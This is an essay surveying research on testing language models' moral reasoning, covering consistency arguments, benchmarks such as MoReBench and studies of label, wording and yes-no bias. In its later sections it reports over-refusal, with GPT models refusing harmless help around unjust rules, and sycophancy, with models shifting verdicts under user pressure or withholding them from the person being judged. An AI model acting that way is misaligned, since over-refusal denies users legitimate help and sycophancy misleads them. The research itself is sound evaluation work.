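We can sometimes tell that two answers can't both be right without knowing which is wrong. For example, a model has made a mistake if it says both that water must contain hydrogen and that water could have lacked it. Logicians can write any number of such questions with a definite answer key. *Position* (2026) recommends a related approach for ethics, arguing that evaluators have concentrated on which values models express and neglected whether models can work out what those values require in practice.

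Such tests don't check the starting points. A bigot who reasons impeccably from his prejudices will pass, and so will someone who thinks water could have lacked hydrogen and reasons correctly from there. In reflective equilibrium, a more demanding method proposed by John Rawls, a person adjusts her judgements about cases and her general principles to fit one another. Cummins compares this to fitting a scientific theory to observations. He thinks the comparison explains the method's authority, but it also means the result depends on how good the original judgements were.

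Consistency does give one firm result about error. A tester puts each yes-or-no question to a model in two wordings that mean the same thing, so that both have the same correct answer. Let N be the number of pairs and d the share of pairs in which the two verdicts differ. In each of those pairs one verdict is "yes" and the other is "no", so exactly one is wrong. That makes dN errors. In the remaining pairs the verdicts are either both right or both wrong. If b is the share of all pairs in which both are wrong, these add 2bN errors. There are 2N verdicts altogether, so

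average error rate = (dN + 2bN) / 2N = d/2 + b

Since b can't be negative, the error rate is at least d/2. If the verdicts differ in 30% of pairs, at least 15% of the verdicts are wrong, whatever the correct answers are. But b could be as high as 70%, so the error rate may be anywhere from 15% to 85%. If the verdicts never differ, as with a model that always answers "no", the error rate is b, which could be anything from zero to 100%.

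The minimum is an average over both wordings, so the mistakes might all be on one of them. Testing more wordings can reveal more mistakes. If a model answers "yes" to seven versions of a question and "no" to three, at least three of the ten answers are wrong.

The proof assumes that the wordings are equivalent and that the question has a correct answer. Sometimes the wordings are clearly equivalent. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" and found models' answers highly sensitive to such changes. It is harder to be sure that the question has a correct answer. MINT's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a research laboratory's overview of the field, reports 60–80% agreement across different wordings of the same dilemmas, but the researchers had picked dilemmas in which both options are defensible.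 If neither option is the right one, the changes in models' answers show instability but not error.

The same proof applies when two models answer the same questions. If they disagree on 30% of the questions, their error rates average at least 15%. If they never disagree, we can't infer anything about their error rates from the proof, but their agreement can still be evidence that they are right. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog suggests that models should converge if they are getting at the truth, and that we could trust them where they do.

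How far to trust the verdicts two models share depends on whether the models make their mistakes independently. Suppose each model judges 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, both will be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so about 94% of their shared verdicts will be correct. If they always make the same mistakes, the figure is 80%, no better than for one model alone. If each model is right only 40% of the time and their mistakes are independent, only about 31% of their shared verdicts will be correct, which is worse than for one model alone.

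Models that learn from much of the same writing will probably share many of its mistakes. A hundred such models could agree about the surgeon because their training texts contain the same discussions of Thomson's article. Agreement between models with different training data would be better evidence of reliability, though any large bodies of human writing probably share common moral opinions.

### Changes that matter and changes that don't

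A model that always outputs "no" will pass any test of stability, so a tester also needs changes that *ought* to alter the verdict. UAB's examples are about lying to one's spouse. Such a lie is usually wrong, but usually not when it protects a surprise party, and it makes no difference whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. Each comparison is a minimal pair, two cases that differ in a single feature.

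We want a model to change its verdict when a lie about an affair becomes a lie about a surprise party, but not when only the weekday changes. A model that condemns every lie will correctly ignore the weekday but will also condemn the lie about the party. One that answers at random will change its verdict in about half the pairs of each kind. The verdict also has to change in the right direction, since a model that excused lies about affairs and condemned lies about parties would still be sensitive to the difference.

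However, deciding which features matter is itself a moral judgement, though often an easier one. People who disagree about assisted suicide mostly agree that it matters whether the patient asked for it. Other pairs of cases assume a disputed moral view. Someone who thinks that only the number of deaths counts will deny that the surgeon and the trolley driver differ in any way that matters, and will say that a model that treats them differently has failed.

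Lazar's laboratory used the models' own rankings as part of the answer key. The researchers turned each of 100 statements describing outcomes into a "ladder" of seven versions, each with more of whatever made the outcome worth choosing. A ladder might run from saving one life to saving a thousand. They first checked that each model ranked the seven versions in the expected order, which it did about 97% of the time. The model then chose between each version and each of 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair, with the order reversed in half the trials. A version higher up the ladder should win more often. If saving ten lives beats some alternative more often than saving a hundred does, the model's choices don't fit its own ranking. The best models scored between 70% and 80% on this test, which measures whether a model's preferences are consistent but not whether they are good.

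*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) says that having one model grade another's sense of what matters poses an "acute bootstrapping problem", because the grader needs the ability that the test is meant to establish. The paper instead proposes checking whether a model picks out the same moral features of a case after a change that shouldn't matter. Lazar describes a test of this kind in which researchers added irrelevant details, distractions or a surrounding chat to 1,000 generated cases. The models mostly picked out the same features anyway. Lazar admits that the test may be too easy, and a model could also pick out the same wrong features both times.

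Haas and colleagues combine several of these ideas in their road map. They identify three difficulties in testing whether a model responds to the considerations that matter.

Haas and colleagues want to address the facsimile problem, that a model may only imitate moral reasoning, with new questions that a model could not answer from memory. In one of their examples, as described by UAB, artificial insemination makes a father his own half-brother. A model that relied on surface cues might mistake this for incest. The same question should also come in several formats, because researchers have found that models can give opposite answers to identical questions when the format changes from multiple choice to short open replies.

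The next difficulty, moral multidimensionality, is that many considerations bear on a case and their importance depends on context. The road map recommends substituting a range of features, some relevant and some not, into each question. Ten features that can each be present or absent make 1,024 versions of a single case. Testing the features one at a time is not enough, because they interact. For example, a surprise party excuses lying to a spouse, but perhaps not if the spouse has begged for no surprises.

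Pluralism complicates testing because moral standards vary across cultures and domains. A model can also answer from more than one moral standpoint, giving a utilitarian's verdict on the surgeon and then a Kantian's. These replies don't contradict each other, because each reports what a theory implies, not whether the surgeon may operate. But if the model gives different verdicts to users in Norway and Japan who both ask what is right, we need to know whether the right answer differs between the two countries before we can call this a mistake. Haas and colleagues suggest a global initiative to develop tests for particular cultures. Such tests could show whether a model knows local norms, but not whether those norms are correct.

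### Reasonable answers instead of correct ones

Snoswell and colleagues would stop looking for the correct verdict in most cases. They follow Rawls in holding that reasonable people can disagree about most complicated moral problems. We don't demand that our neighbours share our opinions, only that they be reasonable, and the paper proposes the same standard for models. A reasonable agent

- reaches verdicts within an acceptable range;
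- can justify them with adequate reasons;
- is consistent across morally similar situations;
- makes reasonable mistakes.

Researchers have studied these unevenly. Of the survey's 69 papers, 28 assess consistency and 27 assess the quality of reasons. The survey counts ten that assess whether verdicts are reasonable, although its discussion later calls this "still untouched". It also criticizes nearly all the test cases for presenting the morally relevant features already picked out. A 200-word summary of a family quarrel, for example, has already left out nearly everything that happened as irrelevant, and deciding what to leave out may be the hardest part of judging the quarrel.

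One way to assess reasons is with a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should include. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) is a benchmark of this type, with 1,000 scenarios and, according to MINT, 23,018 criteria written by experts. With a rubric, two people who disagree about the surgeon can still agree that a good answer must mention the young man's refusal. But a rubric is still expert opinion about what matters, and its scores are hard to interpret. The best models scored around 60–70%, but Lazar objects that nobody had measured how well people would do. His laboratory also found ambiguous criteria in the human rubrics, and the models' scores improved once the researchers removed them.

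Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model's stated reasons influenced its verdicts. A model might answer "no" because that word usually follows descriptions of the surgeon case, and then write a good justification based on consent. None of the papers in the survey tested whether models' stated reasons grounded their verdicts. Minimal pairs are useful here too, because one can remove the supposedly decisive fact and see whether the verdict changes. If the model still answers "no" when the young man volunteers, his refusal can't have been the whole reason.

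The proposal has a more basic limitation as a test of reliability. If the acceptable range for a disputed yes-or-no question includes both answers, a model passes whichever one it gives. Someone also has to decide what the range includes. Lazar describes a reasonable response as one that is well reasoned and within a socially acceptable range. In many past societies that range would have included support for slavery, and some of slavery's defenders argued with skill. Snoswell and colleagues could fairly reply that they want instead agents whose conduct others can predict and with whom people of different views can cooperate. Their standard suits that purpose well, but a model could meet it and still be wrong about most disputed questions.

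### From checkable questions to the rest

Bentham's Bulldog reports a proposal by Carl Shulman for finding correct answers to philosophical questions. Developers would build several highly capable AI systems with different "epistemic constitutions", or general approaches to reasoning. One system might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another to simple general principles. The developers would compare the systems on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting, then trust what the most successful ones said about ethics and the rest of philosophy.

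This method follows Galileo's procedure, using forecasts and theorems instead of towers. It has some appeal because certain bad reasoning habits cause errors in every subject. A system that ignores counterexamples, for instance, will do badly in mathematics and probably in ethics as well. Bentham's Bulldog also argues that although evolution selected people for reproduction rather than philosophy, they gained some philosophical knowledge as a by-product of a more general ability to reason.

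Checkable questions can only separate systems by differences that affect the answers to those questions. Suppose two systems reason identically about numbers, particles and elections, but one holds that animal suffering matters and the other that it doesn't. They get the same score, and adding more theorems to the test won't separate them. Bentham's Bulldog grants that ethics may depend on having the right starting intuitions, which good reasoning alone wouldn't supply, but suggests that training for superintelligence might produce generally accurate intuitions and remove familiar human biases, such as our neglect of scale. We couldn't use the test to check whether it had.

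Part of the proposal can be tested by experiment. Developers could choose a constitution by its results in mathematics and physics, then check whether it also does best in a very different field with checkable answers, such as forecasting elections. If the ranking of constitutions changed from one field to the next, there would be little reason to expect it to hold for ethics. If it stayed the same across many unlike fields, that would be some evidence of general good judgement, though judgement about ethics would still be untested.

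The existing evidence on that step is discouraging but weak. MINT reports that scores on scientific reasoning tests did not predict scores on MoReBench, and that in a 2023 study step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy on a moral test, although it usually helps with mathematics. But people wrote the answer keys to both moral tests, so a system that reasoned its way to moral truths most people had missed would lose marks.

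### If there are no moral truths

If nihilism is true and no moral verdict is correct, the 15% minimum disappears, because two conflicting verdicts no longer guarantee that one is false.

Without an agreed answer key, researchers can still test the factual claims that moral answers rest on, such as that a patient will die without a transplant, because those are still true or false. They can also test how well a model predicts what people will say, using a survey as the key. If 60% of a population think that an act is wrong, a model that estimates 60% has predicted them well. Researchers can also test stability, which matters to users because they don't want advice about a dying parent to depend on whether the options are labelled with numbers or letters. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* goes further and proposes measuring moral competence by structural conditions, without a human baseline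 and before anyone has decided which values a model should have.

Some positions fall between nihilism and the view of Harman's opponents. On one of them, moral truths are truths about what people would value in ideal conditions, for example if they were fully informed and perfectly calm. Bentham's Bulldog thinks AI systems would find such truths easier to discover, because the truths could in principle be verified. In practice nobody can put people in those conditions and ask them, so a tester would still have to extrapolate from what people say in less ideal conditions.

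Moral nihilism leaves modal questions largely unaffected. A moral nihilist can still hold that water could not have lacked hydrogen, and can count a model as mistaken if it says otherwise. It is less clear whether the nihilist can also mark answers about whether Smith knows about the ten coins. That depends on whether the nihilist's doubts about what is right extend to what is justified.

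## How good are models' moral verdicts and reasons?

Researchers have mostly tested models' moral verdicts by comparing them with people's answers. In 2020 Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues published ETHICS, a dataset of short scenarios labelled by people, and in 2021 Jiang, Hwang and colleagues presented Delphi, a model trained on people's moral judgements. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi reproduces common moral intuitions well. Language models later reached "superhuman" scores on ethics datasets, but Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman found in 2022 that models with such scores still made basic moral errors that people rarely make, and that morally irrelevant rewording could reverse a verdict. Kilov and colleagues also object to using people's answers as the standard, because a program that perfectly predicted people's answers in arithmetic would reproduce their mistakes too, such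 as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller.

Models tend to do well when the case is clear. MINT reports that on 1,367 scenarios from a 2023 study, most models chose the commonsense action in unambiguous cases and expressed uncertainty in ambiguous ones. In another study, GPT-4 and Claude 2, like people, rated harm used as a means to an end as worse than harm caused as a side effect. Many philosophers use this distinction to explain the difference between the surgeon and the trolley driver.

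Everyday quarrels are harder to judge. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave seven models more than 10,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. According to MINT, Llama 2 blamed the writer in 79.2% of cases, while Claude Haiku cleared the writer in 86.9%. Haiku therefore blamed the writer in at most 13.1% of cases, so if both models judged the same posts, they disagreed on at least 66%. If each post has a single correct verdict, their average error rate is at least 33%. Each model seems to favour one answer regardless of the post. The seven models' pooled verdicts came close to the human consensus, perhaps because opposite biases cancelled out. Neither Llama 2 nor the models in the two earlier studies are current.

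### What people think of the answers

Some researchers ask people to rate a model's advice instead of comparing its verdicts with an answer key. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion, Mondal and colleagues found that Americans rated ethical advice from GPT-4o slightly higher than advice from the *New York Times* ethics column.

*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), which Google DeepMind lists among its publications, showed people justifications for moral and non-moral choices, some from people and some from language models. Participants guessed the source of each justification and said whether they agreed with it. Their guesses were consistently better than chance, but fewer than 75% were right. Someone who recognised the source half the time and guessed at random otherwise would score 75%, so participants probably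 recognised it less than half the time. They did not prefer the human justifications overall, and in especially difficult moral scenarios they preferred the models' justifications.

The same experiments give a good reason not to treat approval as accuracy. Participants agreed less with a justification if they *believed* a machine had written it, whoever actually wrote it. Since a reader's belief about the author doesn't change a justification's quality, agreement must partly reflect something else. Length, typos and first-person pronouns also affected agreement. Participants tended to disagree with cost-benefit calculations, and Garcia and colleagues suggest this may be because participants expected a machine to reason that way. If so, a model could lose approval for counting lives even when that gives the right answer.

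Post-training on human preferences creates another problem, because people will probably like a chatbot's moral advice whether or not it is correct.

### Picking out what matters

Kilov and colleagues divide moral judgement into five abilities and test each one:

- identifying the features of a case that matter morally;
- deciding how important each feature is;
- saying why it matters;
- combining these reasons into a verdict;
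- noticing what further information would help.

In their first experiment, six models (GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3) and 22 members of the public answered questions about 12 short cases from published datasets. Another 590 people then compared answers in pairs, without knowing which came from a model, and chose the better one on each ability.

From these choices the researchers estimated a number β for each model, setting the human answers at zero. The chance that a rater prefers the model's answer to the human one is then

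P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

GPT-4o had the highest β for identifying what matters, 0.33, which makes P about 58%, a modest advantage. It also did significantly better than people on three of the other four abilities, and no model did significantly worse on any of them. Only GPT-4o did better than people at explaining why features mattered, and only Llama 3.3 did better at reaching a clear conclusion.

Kilov and colleagues suspected that the published cases had made the task too easy. The cases might have been in the models' training data, and their writers had already picked out much of what was morally relevant. An appendix describes how this happens. The writer of a test case leaves out irrelevant details such as the weather and the furniture, uses words such as "steal" that signal a wrong, and finishes with an explicit dilemma. Readers also assume that the remaining details are there for a reason.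 Thomson's surgeon story is selective too, since she tells us that the young man declines but not what he is wearing.

For the second experiment, the researchers took stories from an unpublished collection, had GPT-4o remove the morally loaded language, and asked a moral philosopher to choose the best 12. The relevant features were now mixed in with irrelevant details. For the first ability, the table shows the chance that a rater prefers the model's answer to a layperson's, calculated from the reported β values.

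| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | no significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash also did worse than people at judging how important each feature was. No model differed significantly from people in giving reasons or reaching conclusions. Gemini 1.5 Flash did better than people at identifying missing information, the only area where any model had an advantage. Four models had beaten people at this in the first experiment. But the models were explicitly asked what further information would help, so neither experiment shows that a model would ask a user for a missing fact unprompted.

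The fall in scores has several possible explanations, because the second set of cases had new stories, more neutral wording and more clutter. Minimal pairs, which tell the same story with and without the clutter, would have separated its effect from the others. The comparison also somewhat favored people, because the researchers chose the best of several human answers for each case but took each model's first answer.

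The second experiment used answers from nine of the twelve professional philosophers who took part. Raters didn't judge these answers to be better than the public's on any of the five abilities. Training in moral philosophy may not help with such cases, or lay raters may be unable to recognise the difference it makes. If they can't recognise it, their preferences are weak evidence of which model reasons well. In the first experiment, about 72% of raters on average sided with the majority on each comparison. This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because the larger group would average about 61% if a dozen raters chose at random.

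Lazar, who worked on both experiments, has since tested newer models on 1,000 generated cases, the test in which distractions made little difference to the features that models picked out. A model with only half a billion weights did badly on the cases with distractions, so the test can detect at least gross failures. The experiments with Kilov don't support Lazar's conclusion that models beat humans, "including philosophers", at identifying what matters in written cases. Philosophers took part only in the second, where no model did significantly better at this than even the public. The larger test compared only models' answers, with and without distractions, so it doesn't show how well people would do.

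### Marking the reasons

MoReBench, which Chiu and colleagues published in 2025, uses a mark scheme instead of raters' preferences. The researchers recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, about two-thirds of them with doctorates, who wrote at least 20 criteria for each of the 1,000 dilemmas. A second expert reviewed each list. Criteria have weights from +3, for a critically important point, to −3, for a seriously damaging one. A response satisfies a negative criterion by avoiding the mistake it describes. Ignoring the signs of the weights,

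score = total weight of satisfied criteria / total weight of all criteria

In one dilemma, an AI tutor at a chess academy must decide whether to give fewer hints, because its best students have stopped thinking for themselves. A response earns two points if it considers that stunting the students' thinking will hurt their tournament results. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning missed this link. GPT-5 mini got the points for mentioning both the approaching championship and the coaches' worry about critical thinking, though it's debatable whether the model connected the two.

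The researchers tested 14 models from the GPT-5, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families on 500 of the dilemmas. One of the 14, gpt-oss-120b, also marked the models' final answers and their "thinking traces", the reasoning they generate before answering. Its marks agreed with an expert's about as well as a second expert's did.

| | Thinking traces | Final answers |
|---|---|---|
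| Average score | 55.0 | 72.3 |
| Highest score | 70.3 (Qwen3-30B) | 77.6 (Qwen3-235B) |
| Lowest score | 36.1 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 63.4 (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| Criteria met on integrating considerations | 47.9% | 64.9% |
| Criteria met on avoiding harmful advice | 81.1% | 85.1% |

Chiu and colleagues concentrate on the reasoning traces and conclude that models avoid harm well but reason poorly about how considerations fit together. Their text gives an average score of 41.5% for the second skill, which MINT repeats, but the scores in the paper's results average 47.9%. The traces are also poor evidence in some cases, because companies such as OpenAI tend to release generated summaries of a model's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 36.1 on its traces but 74.3 on its final answers, which suggests that the traces left a lot out. The models did much better on their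 final answers, which are what users read.

Without the human score that Lazar found missing, it is hard to say whether 72% is good. The closest substitute comes from a check on the scoring criteria, for which experts wrote arguments of about 500 words at low, medium and high quality on 30 of the dilemmas. The scores separated the three levels, and the high-quality arguments averaged 53%, lower than any model's final answers. Models often wrote more, and a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. But length can't fully explain the gap, because Claude Sonnet 4 scored 63.4% with answers averaging about 2,100 characters, well under 500 words. The comparison is still rough, since the models answered 500 dilemmas and the experts 30.

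The experts' arguments also show that MoReBench does not test verdicts. A second group wrote high-quality arguments for the opposite conclusions, and these averaged 0.55, almost the same as the first group's. This is a strength if both conclusions are defensible, but if one is wrong, a model can defend it without losing points.

Models' rankings depend on how much one values brevity. When Chiu and colleagues adjusted their scores to penalise length, Claude Sonnet 4's final answers went from last place to first. In a separate set of 150 cases, they told models to reason according to a named moral theory. The models averaged about 65% for Kant's theory and for Bentham's utilitarianism, but 58% for Aristotle's virtue ethics and 57% for David Gauthier's theory, which bases morality on what self-interested bargainers would agree to. These scores measure how well a model can apply a theory, which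 it could do perfectly without being able to tell whether the theory is true.

### Did the tests underrate the models?

Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that MoReBench made models look worse than they are. The benchmark's philosophers had to list everything a good analysis should mention, whereas the models had to give their reasoning and a decision. A sensible answer to a dilemma doesn't include every relevant point, so leaving one out doesn't show that the model was unaware of it.

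They therefore gave models the philosophers' task. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote their own lists of criteria for 100 dilemmas, and gpt-oss-120b checked how many of the philosophers' points appeared in them. The models' lists covered 83.6% to 89.0% of those points, by weight. The models' ordinary answers to the same dilemmas scored only 68 to 72.

A critic could object that a model may list moral considerations without being able to weigh them. A list for the surgeon's case might include the five deaths, the young man's refusal and the damage to patients' trust, and still leave open whether the surgeon may operate. Zhu and Lazar accept that these are different tasks. They take the lists as evidence that models can identify moral considerations, and rely on other results to show that models can weigh them. Comparing the weights that models and philosophers give to the same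 criterion would test the ability to weigh considerations more directly.

The results for small models make the critic's point more pressing. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, captured 86.2%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its ordinary answers scored only 53.5. Perhaps even small models can identify most of what matters morally but can't organise it. Or the task may be easy, because a long list of stock considerations will include most of what any philosopher thinks of. It would help to know how much of one philosopher's list another philosopher's would capture, but the experiment compared each human list only with models' lists. The marking may also have been more lenient for the lists, where the marker looked for the same underlying moral point, than for ordinary answers, where it checked whether the response met the criterion as written.

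Across 100 dilemmas and 11 models, Zhu and Lazar also counted 5,748 points that only a model had included and 2,542 that only the philosopher had. But about four-fifths of the models' surplus is practical wisdom, framing and humility, such as separating facts from assumptions or presenting a dilemma in a balanced way. Zhu and Lazar concede that such advice about how to reason may not count as a moral consideration. On consequences, harms and benefits, the philosophers had slightly more unique points than the models, 917 to 878. GPT-5.4, one of the models tested, helped decide which points were unique, and it had the best ratio of model-only to philosopher-only points.

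Their last argument concerns the wording of the human criteria. They found 5,181 pairs in which a philosopher's criterion and a model's made the same or nearly the same point. The same responses satisfied the philosopher's version 81.4% of the time and the model's 89.4%. The human versions often added requirements, such as addressing something "honestly". Under MoReBench's own instructions, a criterion should reflect what most good responses would include. GPT-5.4 judged that 44% of the human criteria broke this rule and rewrote them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. On the rewritten criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

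This shows that the original scores depended heavily on wording, so we shouldn't read 70% as meaning that a model misses 30% of what matters. The result is weaker evidence that the models reason well. Some human criteria required a response both to identify a consideration and to explain how it affected the conclusion. If a rewrite drops the second requirement, the score goes up because the test no longer checks whether the response weighs the consideration. Gemma 3 4B, another small model, scored 89.0 on the rewritten criteria, almost level with GPT-5.4 at 89.9 and ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 at 84.2, so the test may have become too easy. Scoring MoReBench's deliberately poor human arguments on the rewritten criteria would help settle this. If those also scored 85%, the criteria would not distinguish good reasoning from bad.

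This study includes some models from the original study, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and some that are newer than any in the original, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. It does not cover models released after June 2026. Newer models do not clearly score higher on the original criteria. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.0, compared with 65.5 for Opus 4.1 in the earlier study, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 71.6, below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 75.1.

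### Recognising reasons and acting on them

Lazar separates analytical competence, the ability to recognise and understand reasons, from practical competence, the disposition to act on them. A person can know that she ought to visit her sick father and not go, while another may go even though he is very bad at explaining why he should.

All the tests of reasons described so far measure the analytical kind. Even in MoReBench's scenario about an AI tutor in charge of a chess academy, the model only has to write about what the tutor should do. This matters little if we want to know whether a model is a reliable *judge*. A bigger drawback is that the most detailed tests score the model's reasons and not its verdict.

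A study by Pattison, Manuali and Lazar comes closer to testing conduct. Users asked models for help in getting around rules that were unjust, illegitimate or absurd, in cases where helping would harm nobody. GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not a refusal was justified. Grok helped with many requests that it should have refused. Claude and Gemini distinguished the two kinds of request better, though they too sometimes enforced bad rules. Lazar attributes the refusals to post-training rather than a lack of ability. If he is right, a model might be able to explain what is wrong with a rule and still refuse to help someone get around it.

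Lazar thinks current systems probably reason about morality better than the median human, and that reasoning well about a single written case is "either solved or solvable". He is less confident that a model's judgements fit together across cases, or that it will act on them. MINT, his own laboratory's overview of the field, is much more sceptical and holds that models have learned the outputs of moral reasoning without the processes behind them. That conclusion relies on the second experiment by Kilov and colleagues, which used only 12 cases and models that are now old, and on the 41.5% figure from MoReBench's thinking traces. The later evidence supports Lazar on whether models can find and state the relevant considerations, but neither side has much evidence on whether models weigh them correctly.

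His claim is also limited to written cases, and models seem to do worse with video. Zhu and Lazar cite EgoNormia, a test in which models that process images did far worse than people at judging what social norms require in first-person video. Lazar objects that its multiple-choice questions assume a single right answer, although the clips are often ambiguous. His laboratory has labelled 190 clips for a test with open answers, but it has no human scores to compare with the models', and he makes no definitive claim about how good the models are.

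## Do models' moral answers stay the same when nothing morally relevant changes?

Suppose your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. 404 Media describes two ways of asking what to do. One question is whether you leave the call to help, and the other is whether you stay on the call instead of helping. Someone who would help answers "yes" to the first and "no" to the second, and someone who wouldn't gives the opposite answers. Answering "no" to both makes no sense, because you must either leave or stay.

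These questions are a minimal pair in which only the wording differs. The wording doesn't affect whether you should help, so it shouldn't affect the model's verdict. Competence in Sosa's sense allows some mistakes, so a single flip is only weak evidence that a model lacks it. But frequent flips mean that many verdicts are wrong, if the questions have correct answers. They also cast doubt on the correct verdicts, which the model might have reversed if the user had phrased the question differently.

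### Labels and order

In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) asked models to choose between "Case 1" and "Case 2" in dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The cases differed in who would die. The models, like people, broadly preferred to save humans over pets and more lives over fewer.

Oh and Demberg repeated Takemoto's experiment with a small version of Llama 2 on 50,000 dilemmas and got nearly identical results. When they changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", the model almost always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and nearly all its apparent preferences reversed. This happened partly because the original dataset was unbalanced. Case 1 saved the larger group in about three-quarters of the dilemmas about numbers, and saved the pets in about three-quarters of those about species. A program that always printed "Case 1" would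 therefore have seemed to prefer saving larger groups, and saving pets over people.

They then balanced the dataset and put each dilemma to four models in 16 formats. Some formats swapped the labels or the order of the cases, and others changed only the punctuation or the phrasing of the instructions. The table shows how often the answer differed from the one given in the original format.

| Model (billions of weights) | Average change, "Case 1/2" labels | Average change, "(A)/(B)" labels | Same answer in all 16 formats |
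|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7) | 48% | 58% | 0% |
| Mistral (7) | 20% | 41% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 (8) | 34% | 42% | 1.28% |
| Llama 3.1 (70) | 16% | 25% | 12.61% |

Oh and Demberg conclude that the four models they tested, all now old, lack the capability for moral reasoning in dilemmas. That seems right for Llama 2 but is less clear for Llama 3.1, the largest model. Sixteen random guesses between two answers would all match only about once in 33,000 attempts, so Llama 3.1 was far from guessing. It was most consistent about saving more lives and saving humans over pets, but it still changed 37% of its answers when the researchers swapped the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2".

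### Inaction and the word "no"

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, looked for omission bias, which is a preference for doing nothing, and for a bias towards the word "no", which is easy to confuse with it. A model with only omission bias would stay on the call however the user phrased the question. A model biased towards "no" would answer "no" to both phrasings and contradict itself, which is a mistake on any moral view. Omission bias may also be a mistake, but it is at least consistent, and many philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it.

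An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, compared GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Cheung and colleagues found the same in a second experiment with 490 people, where every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", unlike the human participants. The published study covers GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5. It also found evidence that fine-tuning causes both biases.

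The second bias may have little to do with morality. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, and found that they tend to answer "no" instead. In English, replacing the neutral options A and B with "yes" and "no" increased the number of negative answers by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. So a model that answers "no" to the surgeon question may not be expressing moral caution.

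Newer models have these problems too, though in different forms. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put 20 dilemmas to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, about 1.35 million questions in all. Some questions ask whether the model approves of an action and others whether it opposes it. Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses the action when that means saying "yes", and p₋ the probability that it endorses the same action when that means saying "no". The bias is

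b = p₊ − p₋

A model unaffected by the difference in phrasing scores 0. One that always answers "no" scores −1, because it answers "no" both when asked whether it approves and when asked whether it opposes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned off scored −0.91, so it answered "no" to nearly everything. Huang attributes −0.70 of that score to the word "no" and −0.21 to its position on the page.

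With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.6 Luna had a bias of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed when Huang used neutral labels and balanced their order. Without these controls it scored only −0.08, presumably because a bias against the word "yes" hid the tendency to affirm. Claude Opus 5 showed only small biases at its maximum level of reasoning, but several clear ones with reasoning off. Newer models did not consistently do better.

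Huang also collected the models' decisions in free-form answers, which another model classified. These decisions agreed closely with numerical ratings the models had given separately (median correlation 0.87). So a model's judgments can be fairly steady even when its yes-or-no answers are erratic. In Sosa's terms, forcing a one-word answer may keep a competence from showing, as the dark room does. This only partly excuses the erratic answers, since people often ask yes-or-no questions.

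### When the user disagrees

Researchers call the tendency to go along with users "sycophancy", and a good test has to separate it from a sensible response to new information. A user who says that it is morally permissible for the surgeon to operate after all has given the model an opinion but no new facts about the case, whereas the verdict may well need to change if the user says that the young man has volunteered.

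In *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026), a model sees an image and chooses between two moral verdicts. The user then disagrees, and the model chooses again with the same image in view. The model has no new evidence, so evidence can't explain a reversal, but random variation could. A tester should therefore also ask some questions twice without objecting and compare how often the verdict changes.

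*SWAY* (2026) finds that a user can influence a model's answer without objecting to it. When a question took a view for granted, without adding any facts or arguments, answers moved towards that view across six models and three datasets, one of them on moral judgement. Telling a model not to be sycophantic sometimes backfired. A Llama model agreed with users even more, while Claude Haiku and Claude Opus became more likely to disagree. If a model disagrees with users just to avoid sycophancy, the user's opinion still affects the answer.

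A model can also leave its verdict out of its reply to the person being judged. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault. Models that judged the writer to be in the wrong when asked independently often didn't say so when replying to the writer. This looks more like a lack of candour than of judgement, but the writer still gets bad advice.

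In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) had eight models rate 78 dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then reminded each model of its answer and gave it a persuasive argument for a different point on the scale. The models' average answers moved 30% to 50% of the way to that point when it was at most two steps away, but only 7% to 24% of the way when it was four or more steps away.

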